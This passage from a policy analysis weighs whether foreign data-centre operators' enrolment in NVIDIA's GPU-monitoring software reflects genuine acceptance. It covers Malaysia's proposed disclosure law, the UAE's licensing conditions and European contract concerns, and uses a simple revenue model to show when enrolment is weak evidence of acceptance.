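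On 12 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering its own law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Operators would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. He later said the disclosure would cover only GPUs under US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). Like the totals the EU collects from data centres, these figures would reveal very little about most customers' models.

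Malaysia has a lot to lose by refusing. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the new rule could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. The Commerce Department has also said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them. A government under that much pressure might well comply with monitoring it disliked.

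Confidentiality has come up as a practical problem. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said most Malaysian operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients. Companies that provide only the building and power may not know who uses the GPUs. Tan wants a secure reporting system that identifies affected data centres without exposing commercially sensitive information. Telemetry could cause the same problem for operators whose contracts restrict sharing usage data.

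Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He supported safeguards against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". As a seller, he had less at stake than the companies whose workloads the software would monitor.

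The United Arab Emirates also needs US licences for advanced chips, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Companies there have a reason to accept conditions that help them gain or keep preapproval, whatever they think of the monitoring.

European neoclouds have to work out how the new requirement fits their existing obligations. TecnoAndroid (2026) lists open questions about customer checks, telemetry transmission and audit paperwork, and notes that NVIDIA's announcement doesn't address the contractual or technical consequences. A European company that enrolled would be sending readings of its tenants' work to an American company, so the tenants might ask for new contract terms or insist that it turn those readings off.

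### What enrolment shows when buyers have little choice

A neocloud that acts in its financial interest will enrol as long as

cost of monitoring < value of NVIDIA's chips − value of the best alternative.

The cost includes lost customers and any harm from leaked information. Enrolment shows only that this cost is smaller than the gap on the right, and that gap may be very large.

Suppose a neocloud rents out 1,024 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour each, earning about $17.9 million a year. If Chinese accelerators cost the same to buy and run but earned half as much, switching would lose the company about $9 million a year, so it would enrol in monitoring even if it expected that to cost $8 million a year. If the Chinese chips earned 95 percent as much, switching would lose it only about $0.9 million a year, and enrolment would be much better evidence that the company didn't mind the monitoring.

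In 2025, the publication Transformer judged Chinese accelerators to be far behind American ones in quality and scale. Foreign buyers who switched to Chinese chips would also have to adapt software written for NVIDIA's chips and compete with buyers in China for a limited supply. They might not avoid monitoring either, since Chinese law can require companies to help the country's intelligence services.

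A Chinese buyer has more reason to switch. The US government can cut off its supply of American chips, so it may value a slower domestic chip more than it would on speed alone. The Chinese government may also discourage it from buying American chips, whatever the buyer thinks of the risk.

Transformer describes a concern that mandatory surveillance features could drive foreign governments away from American technology. A location check alone seems unlikely to do this, because it costs buyers so little. Remote control is a more serious threat. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. If the neocloud in the example saw a 5 percent chance each year of losing its licence and a full year's revenue, its expected loss would be $0.9 million. That would cancel out NVIDIA's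 advantage over a Chinese chip that earned 95 percent as much.

### Evidence of genuine acceptance

Better evidence would come from buyers who could refuse monitoring at little cost:

- large American cloud companies, which the requirement for neoclouds doesn't cover, enrolling and staying enrolled
- operators continuing to send workload readings after NVIDIA had agreed to accept only identity and location
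- enrolled and unenrolled neoclouds charging the same rent for the same GPUs, after allowing for differences in service
- governments choosing monitored chips for their own sensitive work when they could get equally good unmonitored ones
- China's regulator testing the chips, publishing the results and then letting companies buy them freely

NVIDIA's figure of more than 100,000 monitored GPUs is some evidence of voluntary use, because it predates the requirement for all foreign neoclouds to enrol. But it may include Southeast Asian partners that already had to. Other operators may have enrolled to find faulty GPUs, before NVIDIA made the software part of its export compliance. The number of operators now leaving, among those free to do so, would be more informative than the total number of monitored GPUs.
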